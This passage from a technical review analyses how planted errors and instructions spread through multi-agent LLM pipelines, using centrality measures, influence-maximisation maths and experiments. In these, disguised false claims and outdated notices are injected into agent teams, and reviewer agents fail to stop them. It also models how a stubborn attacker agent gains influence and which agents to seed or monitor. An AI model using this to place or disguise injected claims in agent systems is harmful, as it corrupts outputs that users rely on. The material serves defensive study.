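| Seeded agent | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summariser | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Out-degree uses only the one-step column. Reachability adds up each row, and harmonic closeness does the same after dividing each number by its distance. More generally, *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) proves that the standard measures all process their data in the same way and differ only in which facts about a node's position they use, so they agree only if all those facts put the nodes in the same order. Here the Planner ranks first at one step and the Reader at three and four, so some measures had to disagree.

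### The most harmful seed depends on β

A developer wants to know how many other agents will adopt an error that starts at a given agent, but none of these scores measures that. In a small loop-free pipeline, the developer can calculate the number directly. Suppose again that β is the same on every edge, each agent runs once and nobody corrects the error.

An error at the Planner reaches each Worker with probability β. It reaches the Reviewer through either Worker with probability β<sup>2</sup>, so the Reviewer escapes only if both routes fail. The expected number of downstream adoptions is therefore

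D(Planner) = 2β + 1 − (1 − β<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>

An error at the Summariser has to get past the Planner first, and an error at the Reader has to get past the Summariser:

D(Summariser) = β(1 + D(Planner))

D(Reader) = β(1 + D(Summariser))

At β = 0.5, the Planner is the worst place for an error. At β = 0.9, the order is reversed:

| Seeded agent | Adoptions, β = 0.5 | Katz estimate, β = 0.5 | Adoptions, β = 0.9 | Katz estimate, β = 0.9 |
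|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.76 | 3.42 |
| Summariser | 1.22 | 1.25 | 3.39 | 3.98 |
| Reader | 1.11 | 1.13 | 3.95 | 4.48 |
| Each Worker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is low, few errors survive more than one step, so D depends mainly on the number of direct readers and is close to β times out-degree. As β approaches 1, almost every error reaches every agent it can, and D approaches reachability. Wan and colleagues describe a hybrid measure by Ma and Ma that rests on the same reasoning and gives more weight to degree when the spreading probability is small.

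The ranking of the Planner, the Summariser and the Reader changes when β is about 0.67, where an error at any of the three causes about two adoptions. The values of β that Xie and colleagues fitted to their codeword runs lie both above and below this point. Identifying which of the three agents to worry about most therefore requires knowing β as well as the shape of the pipeline.

### Katz centrality and overcounting

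Out-degree counts routes of one step, a point that *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks and Cycles* (2025) credits to Bovet and Makse. Katz centrality counts routes of every length but gives less weight to longer ones. Each agent starts with a score of 1 and adds a fraction α of the score of every agent that reads it:

k(j) = 1 + α Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> k(i)

The Katz centrality scores for all agents are k = (I − αA<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>**1**, where **1** is a list of ones and A<sup>T</sup> is the adjacency matrix A with its rows and columns swapped. *Network Connectivity Under a Probabilistic Node Failure Model* (Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula without the swap because its edges run both ways. It also states that α must stay below 1/ρ(A), where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, or the sum over routes grows without end. A loop-free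 pipeline has a spectral radius of 0, so any α is allowed.

Setting α to β and subtracting the 1 that Katz counts for the agent itself gives the Katz estimates in the table. Like any simple sum over paths, they are too high wherever two routes meet. With β at 0.9, Katz adds 0.81 for each of the two routes from the Planner to the Reviewer. The total is 1.62 adoptions by the Reviewer, whose true probability of adopting the error is 0.96. The Planner's estimate is 3.42 adoptions, although it can reach only three agents.

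Katz centrality's ranking of the three agents is more accurate than its scores. It places the crossover at 0.71 instead of 0.67, so the ranking is wrong only between those values. The error would be larger in a pipeline where ten Workers report to one Reviewer, because Katz would count the Reviewer ten times.

### Betweenness

Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between other agents:

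B(v) = Σ<sub>s,t</sub> σ<sub>st</sub>(v) / σ<sub>st</sub>

Here σ<sub>st</sub> is the number of shortest routes from s to t, and σ<sub>st</sub>(v) is the number of those that pass through v. The Planner scores 6, because every route from the Reader or the Summariser to either Worker or the Reviewer passes through it. The Summariser scores 4, each Worker scores 1.5, and the Reader and the Reviewer score 0. The formula doesn't contain β, so the Planner ranks first however easily agents adopt errors.

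The Reader has a betweenness of zero but 3.95 expected adoptions at β = 0.9 because the two numbers measure different things. *Adjustable reach in a network centrality based on current flows* (2020) uses Borgatti's terms for the difference. A radial measure, such as closeness, scores the routes that start at a node, while a medial measure, such as betweenness, scores the routes that pass through it. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes a node with high betweenness as able to help, filter or control what flows between others. Betweenness is therefore more useful for deciding where to put a filter than for finding where an error would do the most damage.

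Even as a guide to filtering, betweenness has a weakness, because it ignores all but the shortest routes. Suppose the developer lets the Reviewer read the Summariser's page directly. The shortest route from the Summariser to the Reviewer is now a single edge, and the Planner's betweenness falls from 6 to 4, level with the Summariser's. Yet the Planner still sends the same assignments to the same Workers, and their work still reaches the Reviewer. Newman objects that information in most networks doesn't travel only along shortest paths, and proposes counting the routes of a random walker instead. Flow betweenness, which *Power and Control in Complex Networks* traces to Freeman and colleagues in 1991, is an earlier attempt to include the alternative routes.

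### What is travelling

Stephen Borgatti turned such objections into a general argument in *Centrality and network flow* (2005). He classified what moves through a network by the route it can take and by how it passes from one node to the next. The route may be limited to shortest paths, to paths that never revisit a node, or to trails that never reuse an edge, or it may be a walk with no restriction. What moves may be handed over, so that the sender no longer has it, copied to one neighbour at a time, or broadcast to all neighbours at once.

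Borgatti then simulated different kinds of flow and compared the results with the standard centrality formulas. Each formula was fully correct only for the flow it was designed for, and the most common ones didn't suit most of the flows that researchers study. Borgatti and Everett's *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* (2006) reduces the argument to how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to get there. A centrality score is then a fallible prediction of one of these quantities.

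PageRank shows why the way something moves matters. Its formula is

p(i) = (1 − d)/n + d Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> p(j) / out(j)

with d usually 0.85 and n the number of agents. It describes a single token that an agent hands to one of its readers at random, and that occasionally jumps to a random agent instead. (It also jumps when it reaches an agent with no readers.) An agent's score is the share of time the token spends there. In the printer example, the Reviewer scores 0.32, the Planner 0.18 and the Reader 0.07, so PageRank shows where things end up. Reversing every edge gives a score for senders, and then the Reader leads with 0.28.

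*Centrality measure based on continuous-time quantum walks and experimental realization* (2017) lists PageRank among the measures for material that a node sends along several edges at once. But PageRank divides a node's score by out(j), its number of outgoing edges, so a Planner with two readers passes half its score to each. This split fits a job assigned to one Worker better than a message that both Workers read. It resembles the case in which Niu and colleagues had each agent divide a fixed amount of exposure among its readers.

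A copied instruction spreads by broadcast, because an agent that repeats it keeps its own copy and everyone who reads the output receives one. The expected number of adoptions, D, measures this spread directly. Out-degree approximates D well when agents rarely obey the instruction, and reachability does when they nearly always obey it.

When agents check a fact before repeating it, the fact still spreads by copying, but β varies between edges. An agent that can open the supplier's page is more likely to stop a false claim than one that can't. One can still calculate D with a separate β for each edge, but a score based on the graph alone doesn't reflect these differences.

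None of the measures above fits an agent that repeats a claim only when several sources agree, because each measure treats a single route as enough. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) offers a theory for agents that respond to how many of their contacts have shared something. The theory can predict how many fewer initial sharers a cascade needs when those sharers are hubs. In networks where some agents have far more links than others, the outcome depends most on how the hubs respond. The paper tests the theory on synthetic networks with few closed loops, and the theory becomes less accurate when an agent's contacts are also linked to each other, as they are in many meshes of agents.

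An opinion weakens when an agent averages it with other evidence. If the Summariser calls a supplier excellent and the Planner's own evidence suggests it is mediocre, the Planner may settle on good and pass that on. How much the opinion weakens depends on how many other sources the Planner has. *ValueFlow* (2026) roughly accounts for this when predicting shifts in agents' values. Its predictor multiplies β by the share of output agents within reach and divides by one plus the number of agents that the altered agent reads. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, described below, handles averaging properly.

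### Two eigenvectors in a pipeline with a loop

Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores. The scores e satisfy

Ae = λe

where λ is the spectral radius of A. In the loop-free printer example, λ is 0 and the measure is useless, since it gives the Reviewer the entire score and everyone else zero. Adding the edge from the Reviewer to the Planner raises λ to 1.26, and the measure starts to work.

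With one-way edges, however, there are two sets of scores. The right eigenvector r solves Ar = λr, so an agent's score depends on the agents it reads. The left eigenvector l solves A<sup>T</sup>l = λl, so its score depends on the agents that read it. Scaled so that the Planner has 1 in both, they are:

| Agent | Right eigenvector (where an error accumulates) | Left eigenvector (how much harm a seed does) |
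|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 0.63 |
| Summariser | 0 | 0.79 |
| Planner | 1 | 1 |
| Each Worker | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Reviewer | 1.26 | 0.79 |

The labels follow from the simplified spread equation, in which each round multiplies the adoption probabilities s(t) by (1 − δ)I + βA. Add up those probabilities with the left eigenvector's scores as weights. The weighted total grows by exactly the factor 1 − δ + βλ in every round:

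l · s(t+1) = (1 − δ + βλ) l · s(t)

Its size at any later time therefore depends only on its size at the start, which is l<sub>j</sub> if the error begins at agent j. If agents keep some of what they have adopted from one round to the next, the probabilities settle into the proportions of the right eigenvector, wherever the error began.

The Reader's two scores show the difference. No agent passes anything to the Reader, so errors never build up there and its right score is zero. But an error that starts at the Reader can enter the loop through the Summariser and the Planner, and eventually produces 63% as much adoption as one that starts at the Planner.

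Xie and colleagues use a single eigenvector for both purposes. They note that errors grow along the principal eigenvector of A and conclude that the most dangerous seed is the agent with the largest entry in it. With their convention for A, that is the right eigenvector. Under their rule, the most dangerous seed in the printer example is the Reviewer instead of the Planner, and an error at the Reader is harmless. When every edge runs both ways, A and A<sup>T</sup> are identical and the rule is exact. In a two-way star with five leaves, both eigenvectors give the hub √5 times the score of a leaf. With one-way edges, the two eigenvectors generally differ, and the left one identifies the most dangerous seed. Katz scores as defined above approach the left eigenvector as α nears 1/ρ(A).

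Neither eigenvector depends on β or δ, so the ranking they give stays the same however easily agents adopt errors. They miss the reversal between β = 0.5 and β = 0.9 because they describe what happens after many rounds in which adoption is still rare. With only six agents, adoption can soon become common. At β = 0.9, an error at the Planner reaches nearly all the agents below it in its first pass, before the long-run proportions form. For a small pipeline that runs for two or three rounds, calculating or simulating those rounds is more informative than using the eigenvectors.

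### Influence when agents average opinions

Morris DeGroot's 1974 model of opinion change has each member of a group repeatedly replace its opinion with a weighted average of others' opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen added an attachment to the member's starting view. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply their version to language-model agents. If s<sub>i</sub> now stands for agent i's starting view and b<sub>i</sub>(t) for its view in round t, then

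b<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = γ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub> + (1 − γ<sub>i</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> b<sub>j</sub>(t)

The weight w<sub>ij</sub> is how much attention agent i gives agent j, and each agent's weights add to 1. The stubbornness γ<sub>i</sub> runs from 0 for an agent with no attachment to its starting view to 1 for an agent that never changes its view. Abedini and colleagues include another parameter for how much of its latest view an agent retains, which is set to zero here. Their table of notation describes w<sub>ij</sub> as the attention j gives i, but their equation uses it as defined above.

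To find where the opinions settle, set b(t+1) equal to b(t). Writing Γ for the matrix with the stubbornness values on its diagonal and W for the matrix of weights, this gives

b = Γs + (I − Γ)Wb

b = (I − (I − Γ)W)<sup>−1</sup> Γs

The final views are therefore weighted averages of the starting views. An agent's influence is the weight of its starting view in the group's average final view, and the influences add up to 1. The inverse matrix sums over routes, as Katz centrality does. Katz overcounts because every extra route adds to the total, whereas here an agent with more sources gives less weight to each.

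Take a group of three in which the Planner reads both Workers and gives them equal weight, and each Worker reads only the Planner. All three have a stubbornness of 0.5. The Planner starts by rating a supplier 0.9 and each Worker starts at 0.3. The settled views P and W must satisfy

P = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × W

W = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × P

The solution is P = 0.7 and W = 0.5. The average final view is 0.57, compared with an average starting view of 0.5, because the Planner's position gives it more than a third of the influence. Changing one agent's stubbornness changes the shares considerably:

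| Stubbornness | Planner's influence | Worker 1's influence | Worker 2's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Worker 1 at 1, the others at 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Planner at 1, both Workers at 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A Worker that never changes its answer has more influence than a Planner at the centre of the group. No score calculated from the graph alone could show this, because the graph is the same in all three rows.

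Abedini and colleagues prove that an attacker that never changes its view has the most influence as the hub of a star, less in a complete graph and least as a leaf of a star, provided the other agents are equally open to persuasion and the attacker receives the same weight from those who read it. For six agents that give equal weight to everyone they read, with the other five at a stubbornness of 0.5, their formulas give the attacker 58% of the influence as a hub, 31% in a complete graph and 23% as a leaf. As the group grows, the attacker's share falls towards zero in the complete graph and as a leaf, but never drops below 50% as a hub. If the other agents have no attachment to their starting views, the attacker eventually brings every agent connected to it round to its view, even from a leaf, and its position affects only how quickly this happens.

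*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) treats each handoff as a compromise between the stance an agent receives and the stance its own evidence supports. In a one-way chain where every agent gives its own evidence a weight of 0.3 (its stubbornness), the first agent's view keeps 70% of its weight at each handoff and 17% after five. By comparison, an instruction copied with probability β = 0.7 at each handoff has a 17% chance of arriving at full strength after five, and otherwise does not arrive at all.

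Averaging can never produce a view more extreme than the most extreme starting view, so the model can't represent an agent that exaggerates what it reads. Yet *Hallucination Cascade* records amplification as one of the outcomes for planted errors. The model is also of little use for studying instructions, which an agent usually either obeys or doesn't.

### Choosing several agents

The two agents with the highest individual scores are often a poor choice of pair, because their effects may overlap. In the printer example at β = 0.5, the Planner and the Summariser are the two most harmful single seeds. Seeding both gives an expected total of 3.44 agents with the error, counting the seeds, while seeding the Planner and the Reader gives 3.94. The first total is lower because the Summariser contributes mainly by infecting the Planner, which already has the error.

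In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos studied the general problem of choosing k seeds to maximise expected reach, which they called influence maximisation. No known method solves this problem both exactly and quickly for every large network. They proved that a greedy method, which picks the best single seed and then repeatedly adds the seed that increases expected reach the most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected reach.

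The proof depends on diminishing returns: a seed never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. If the seeds chosen so far fall short of the best possible reach, adding all k seeds of the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those seeds separately sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks a seed at least that good each time, so after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the original gap is left. That is 25% for two seeds and below 1/e, or about 37%, for any number.

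Trying all fifteen pairs of the six agents shows that greedy selection finds the most harmful pair at both values of β. It picks the Planner and then the Reader at 0.5, and the same two in reverse order at 0.9. The most harmful single seed therefore depends on β, but the most harmful pair is the same at both values. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses a shortcut in networks of 18 to 42 agents. Citing Kempe and colleagues, it makes the most-followed agent the persuader, and it places any second persuader relatively far from the first, which also reduces overlap.

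The guarantee holds when each exposure has an independent chance of spreading the contagion, which is the rule Xie and colleagues build on, and when thresholds are drawn at random. It can fail when thresholds are fixed. For example, if the Reviewer accepts a claim only when both Workers make it, seeding the first Worker has no effect on the Reviewer, but then seeding the second makes it accept the claim.

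The same greedy argument applies to choosing which agents to monitor, if the aim is to notice each error at one or more of them. An error needs to be noticed only once, so returns diminish as more agents are monitored. Suppose β is 0.5 and an error is equally likely to start at any of the six agents. Monitoring the Reviewer alone would catch 46% of errors, more than monitoring any other single agent. Adding the Summariser, the best second choice, raises this to 66%. The Reviewer is the best single choice despite a betweenness of zero, but errors that reach it from other agents have already affected those agents.

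Choosing agents to block an error is harder, because two checks can reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the Planner has the error and β is 0.9. Making Worker 1 immune lowers the Reviewer's risk from 96% to 81%, and making Worker 2 immune as well lowers it to zero. Because the second check reduces the risk far more than the first, the greedy guarantee no longer holds. A developer who tested the checks one at a time might wrongly give up after the first.

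In a pipeline with loops, another aim is to lower the spectral radius. Finding the best set of nodes to remove for this is also impractical in large networks. In four large networks with two-way links, Cavallaro and colleagues found that removing the nodes with the most links lowered the spectral radius most on average. They consider this method a workable substitute for a purpose-built algorithm. When edges are one-way, counting outgoing links may not show which node to remove. In the printer example with feedback, the Summariser and the Reviewer each have an out-degree of 1, but removing the Summariser leaves the spectral radius at 1.26, while removing the Reviewer breaks both loops and lowers it to 0.

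## Experiments on messages passed down a line of models

The adoption probability β treats a handoff as a yes-or-no event. Real agents also shorten, rephrase and calculate, so they may pass on something different from what they received. The most direct way to study this is to pass a text down a line of models and compare each version with the original.

### The telephone game as an experiment

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on people since Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). In a transmission chain, one participant reads a text and reproduces it, the next works only from that version, and so on. Researchers can trace every change to a particular handoff. Small changes in the same direction also add up, so a chain can reveal a bias too slight to notice in one person.

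*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with language models. Each chain had 50 steps, each handled by a fresh copy of the same model. Depending on the instruction, the model rephrased the text without changing its meaning, wrote a new text inspired by it, or continued it. There were 1,800 chains, five for each combination of 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions. At every step, software scored the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

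Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity kept roughly its original spread when models rephrased texts, but changed more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

Results after one step often didn't predict results after a whole chain. When the models took inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who used a one-step test to choose the less toxic model would have picked the more toxic one for a long chain.

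### Attractors

Perez and colleagues describe this drift with a concept from research on human culture. An attractor is a value that texts tend to move towards wherever they start. To find it, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score after 50 steps from its score at the start:

final = I + s × initial

If each further 50 steps have the same effect and s is between −1 and 1, the score approaches I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, the share of the remaining distance that the score covers in 50 steps. For example, if I is 0.2 and s is 0.6, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.4. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 0 moves up to 0.2, and one that starts at 0.9 moves down to 0.74. The same chain can therefore amplify a slant in one text and weaken it in another.

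The earlier equation for errors with correction has the same form. Its attractor is the long-run error share, e/(e + c), and its strength per stage is e + c.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it, probably because having to preserve the meaning leaves less room for a model's own tendencies. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, strengthened attraction when Llama 3 8B rephrased a text or took inspiration from it. It did not do so when the model continued a text, a task that already gave it plenty of freedom.

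Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. Their strength measure shows how little a chain's final score depends on its initial one. If the two were unrelated, the strength would be a perfect 1, even if the final scores were scattered everywhere. The positivity scores of both Llama models ended up in two clusters, so a single attractor position might describe few of their texts. The evidence that tone and length drift is stronger than the evidence that each chain converges on a single value.

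### Facts lost in translation

A text can keep its tone and length while its facts change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by having models translate English documents into another language and back again, up to 100 times. They took 150 documents each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They used another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check how many facts in each English version agreed with the original.

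One news report began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. The number 50,000 appeared in every version shown, but it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation, so a check for the number alone would have missed these errors.

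Thai caused the fastest loss of facts in all six combinations of model and collection. On the news reports, the average decline was about 4.5 times as steep through Thai as through French for Llama, and about 5.4 times for Mistral. Script can't fully explain the differences between languages, though Mohamed and colleagues contrast Latin script with other scripts. Mistral lost facts faster through Vietnamese, which uses Latin script, than through Chinese in all three collections. The amount of each language in a model's training data, which the researchers also suggest, seems a more likely cause.

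They expected a mixture of two models to do more damage than either model alone. The results don't really show this. When translating through French, the mixture lost facts at about the same average rate as Mistral, the weaker model. When translating through Thai, it did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone. The mixture seems to do worse than Llama only because a weaker translator does some of the work, not because mixing models causes extra harm.

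Adding more languages and a third model to the chain often increased distortion. However, each round through several languages involves more translations, so a greater loss per round doesn't mean that variety itself is harmful. Limiting the temperature and using stricter prompts reduced distortion, but neither eliminated it.

These chains are close to the case in the arithmetic where no errors are corrected. Once a translation has turned the lorry into a bus, later models can restore the lorry only by luck, because they don't have the original report. The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024, and few real pipelines translate a text 100 times. The results are therefore useful for comparing languages and prompts, but not for estimating how many facts a current pipeline would lose in five steps.

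### When later agents still have the question

Later agents are more likely to correct an error if they receive more than the previous agent's output. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. The paper covers 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains, which produced 1,250 answers on ten subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. It splits each answer into claims and scores them for hallucination (false or unsupported content) by comparing them with reference facts and asking a model to judge them. Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

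The chains weakened errors, as measured by the average score. It fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

But the model changed along with the position. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so the final score could be lower simply because Llama scores better. Other runs used the models in different orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it went first in the main runs. Roughly three fifths of the fall therefore remains when the same model is compared in both positions. This is decent evidence that later agents improve on earlier answers by this measure, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

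Factual accuracy, which the paper measures separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model working alone scored 0.792, and one that could consult retrieved documents scored 0.815. An agent can lower its hallucination score by removing a doubtful claim or making it vague, but doing so may also remove correct details.

The changes to individual claims fit this explanation. Across both handoffs, agents corrected 35.2% of the claims tracked, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, preserved the error in 21.3% and amplified it in 7.3%. A further 3.8% had been correct, but agents damaged or needlessly removed them.

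Agents corrected 31.8% of claims at the first handoff and 38.6% at the second, whereas the arithmetic without correction assumes that every error survives. If these rates applied to every error, about 42% of errors would get through both handoffs uncorrected, or about 28% if deleted claims also count as removed errors. These are rough estimates, because the percentages include some claims that were true to begin with.

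The score depended more on the subject than on the number of handoffs. It averaged 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes, a larger difference than between the first and last answers in a three-agent chain, so a single error rate wouldn't show this variation. *Hallucination Cascade* also describes chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but gives no separate results for them. Its correction rates therefore don't show how often agents correct a planted error, or whether improvement continues beyond three agents.

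### When an error changes form

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a pipeline where each agent after the first received only the previous agent's text. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned these into a report, and a Reviewer checked that the report was consistent. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

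The paper's example starts with a false figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost of goods sold, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The Writer explains that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the analysis. If the Analyst's calculation is correct, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so costs actually fell by about 4%.

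An error in this form is harder to detect than a repeated one. Anyone with the filing can look up $71.2 billion and see that it's wrong. To check the 8.3%, they need the figures for both years and have to know how the Analyst combined them. The phrase "cost headwinds" fits many figures, so it doesn't show which one to check. Looking for inconsistencies doesn't help either, because the calculation and the explanation agree with each other, as both follow from the same false figure.

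Singh and Pawar measured this by asking GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without showing it the source, and by using a program to compare numbers with known correct values. The last column below comes from a separate run of the pipeline, with a different model and no checks, and shows how many planted figures remained at each stage.

| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected | Planted figures still present in a separate run |
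|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% |

Detection falls most when the Analyst and the Writer transform the material. It hardly changes at the Reviewer, which mostly edits. This supports the idea that detection depends more on transformation than on the number of handoffs.

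However, an error can also go undetected because it has dropped out of the text. In the separate run, about a third of the planted figures were missing from the Writer's finished text. Some were probably harmless omissions, while others may have survived as a percentage or phrase that the program couldn't match. Singh and Pawar report that 23.7% of errors reached the final report undetected by either method, but that figure must include some that never reached it. The 60.7% is an undercount, because it leaves out conclusions that rest on a false figure without repeating it.

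The last column also shows that survival varied by stage, so a single rate describes this chain poorly. The Analyst kept about 95% of the figures it received, the Writer 71% and the Reviewer 92%.

### Escape probabilities

In another run, Singh and Pawar put a checking program, or gate, after each of the first three agents to compare numbers with reference values and pass corrections on. The share of planted errors that each gate missed, which they call the escape probability, was 24.6% after the Researcher, 48.3% after the Analyst and 89.3% after the Writer. They conclude that errors become almost impossible to correct once they are part of a narrative.

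The rise is partly a result of how they calculated it. The percentages and their margins of error imply that they divided by all 346 planted errors each time, although the earlier gates had already removed many. Dividing by the figures still present gives a different picture:

| Gate after | Share of all planted errors caught | Planted figures still present | Approximate share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
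| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

By this estimate, the chances of escape are about 22%, 26% and 57%. Errors are still harder to catch in the Writer's prose, but the Analyst's calculations make much less difference than in the published figures.

Singh and Pawar multiply the escape probabilities of their three gates to predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but they measured 16.2%. The prediction treats the gates as independent, but they tended to miss the same errors. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%. The other 23.1% got past every gate, yet only 16.2% survived, so some must have disappeared without being caught.

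A single check at the end left 58.4% of errors in the report, almost as many as the 60.7% left with no check. But the end check could only flag errors, while the gates could also pass on corrections. The comparison therefore shows that being able to correct errors helps, but doesn't show that a late check fails to find them. In the earlier test, the program still detected 67.1% of errors in the Reviewer's output.

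Errors can persist because their source is lost, but also because a model can build on an error even when it has the knowledge to reject it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues studied single models that gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of them as wrong, GPT-4 recognised 87% and Llama 2 70B recognised 94%. An agent that receives a wrong answer from another agent may also build on it, although this experiment didn't test that.

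### How much the instructions decide

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) argues that in many experiments with groups of language models, the instructions given to the models produce the results. It examines 576 studies and proposes six conditions for using such groups to draw conclusions about people. One condition is that the instructions shouldn't steer the models towards the behaviour under study. For example, a 2025 telephone-game experiment by Liu and colleagues told the models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" and then measured how accurate the messages remained.

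To test the effect of this instruction, *The PIMMUR Principles* repeats the experiment with 15 agents running GPT-3.5. Some chains kept the original instruction, some received no instruction about accuracy, and some were told to be as inaccurate as possible. Each condition used 20 texts and five runs per text, making 300 chains in total. A separate model measured how close each version stayed to the original text in meaning.

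Without the accuracy instruction, messages lost their original meaning significantly faster. The difference between chains with no such instruction and chains told to be inaccurate was not statistically significant, but the p-value was 0.079, so a larger experiment might find a difference. The evidence that asking for accuracy helps is much stronger, though it comes from one old model.

The objection matters most for claims about human rumours. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of how groups of machines behave in their own right, and most of the chain findings are about machines. It does criticise Perez and colleagues for using agents that only paraphrase messages and have no memory in which to absorb them. But Perez and colleagues deliberately varied the instruction and reported its effect, and Mohamed and colleagues found that stricter prompts reduced distortion. Comparisons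 that keep the prompt the same, such as French with Thai, also largely avoid the objection.

The absolute rates are more sensitive to the pipeline's design. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the Analyst had to use only the Researcher's output, and the Reviewer had to check consistency without seeing the filing, so neither could look up the true figure. The 60.7% survival rate therefore reflects this division of work as well as how readily the models accept errors. It might be very different if the Reviewer had access to the filing.

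## Experiments on network shape and planted errors

In a chain, each agent receives only one version of the information. In other network shapes, an agent may read the work of several others, some of which have the right answer, or get its own work back with comments. The extra links let an error spread by more routes, but they also give agents more chances to notice it.

Experimenters study how errors spread by planting an error in one agent and varying whose output each agent reads. Some count how many agents adopt the error, while others check only whether the group's final answer changes. These measures can give different results. If only the Reviewer in the printer example adopts an error, the count is just one agent, but the recommendation is still wrong.

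### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues built a small team of agents in each of six software frameworks. They gave the entry agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. At each step, they counted how many agents had adopted the notice.

| Framework | Shape | Agents | How adoption grew | Average final share of agents |
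|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | Stage by stage | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | Stage by stage | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | Sharp jump once the hub adopted it | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | Sharp jump once the hub adopted it | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | Almost at once, within three steps | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | Almost at once, within three steps | 100% |

Network shape affected how adoption grew much more than its final level. But the teams were tiny, so an error that agents nearly always adopt would soon reach everyone in any of these shapes. Even the difference in speed is uncertain, because Xie and colleagues describe each framework as choosing one agent to act at each step. If so, reaching three agents in three steps is no faster than a chain.

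All six teams included a reviewer, but the reviewers didn't reliably stop the notice, perhaps partly because some of them saw very little. The CrewAI reviewer, for example, answered to a manager and didn't read the other workers' messages directly. A reviewer without a current list of data sources would also have had nothing to check the notice against.

The 100% figures depend heavily on where the researchers put the notice, because an agent is supposed to follow its standing instructions. In separate runs, they sent a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the final output. A plainly stated claim almost always failed, although it succeeded in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on multi-step maths problems. A disguised claim succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it succeeded in 32% to 52%. The six-framework results therefore show how far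 a claim spreads once the first agent has good reason to accept it, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

CrewAI and LangGraph both use star-shaped networks, yet disguised claims succeeded at least 98% of the time in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues attribute such differences between frameworks to how each one routes and combines messages. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the network's shape alone.

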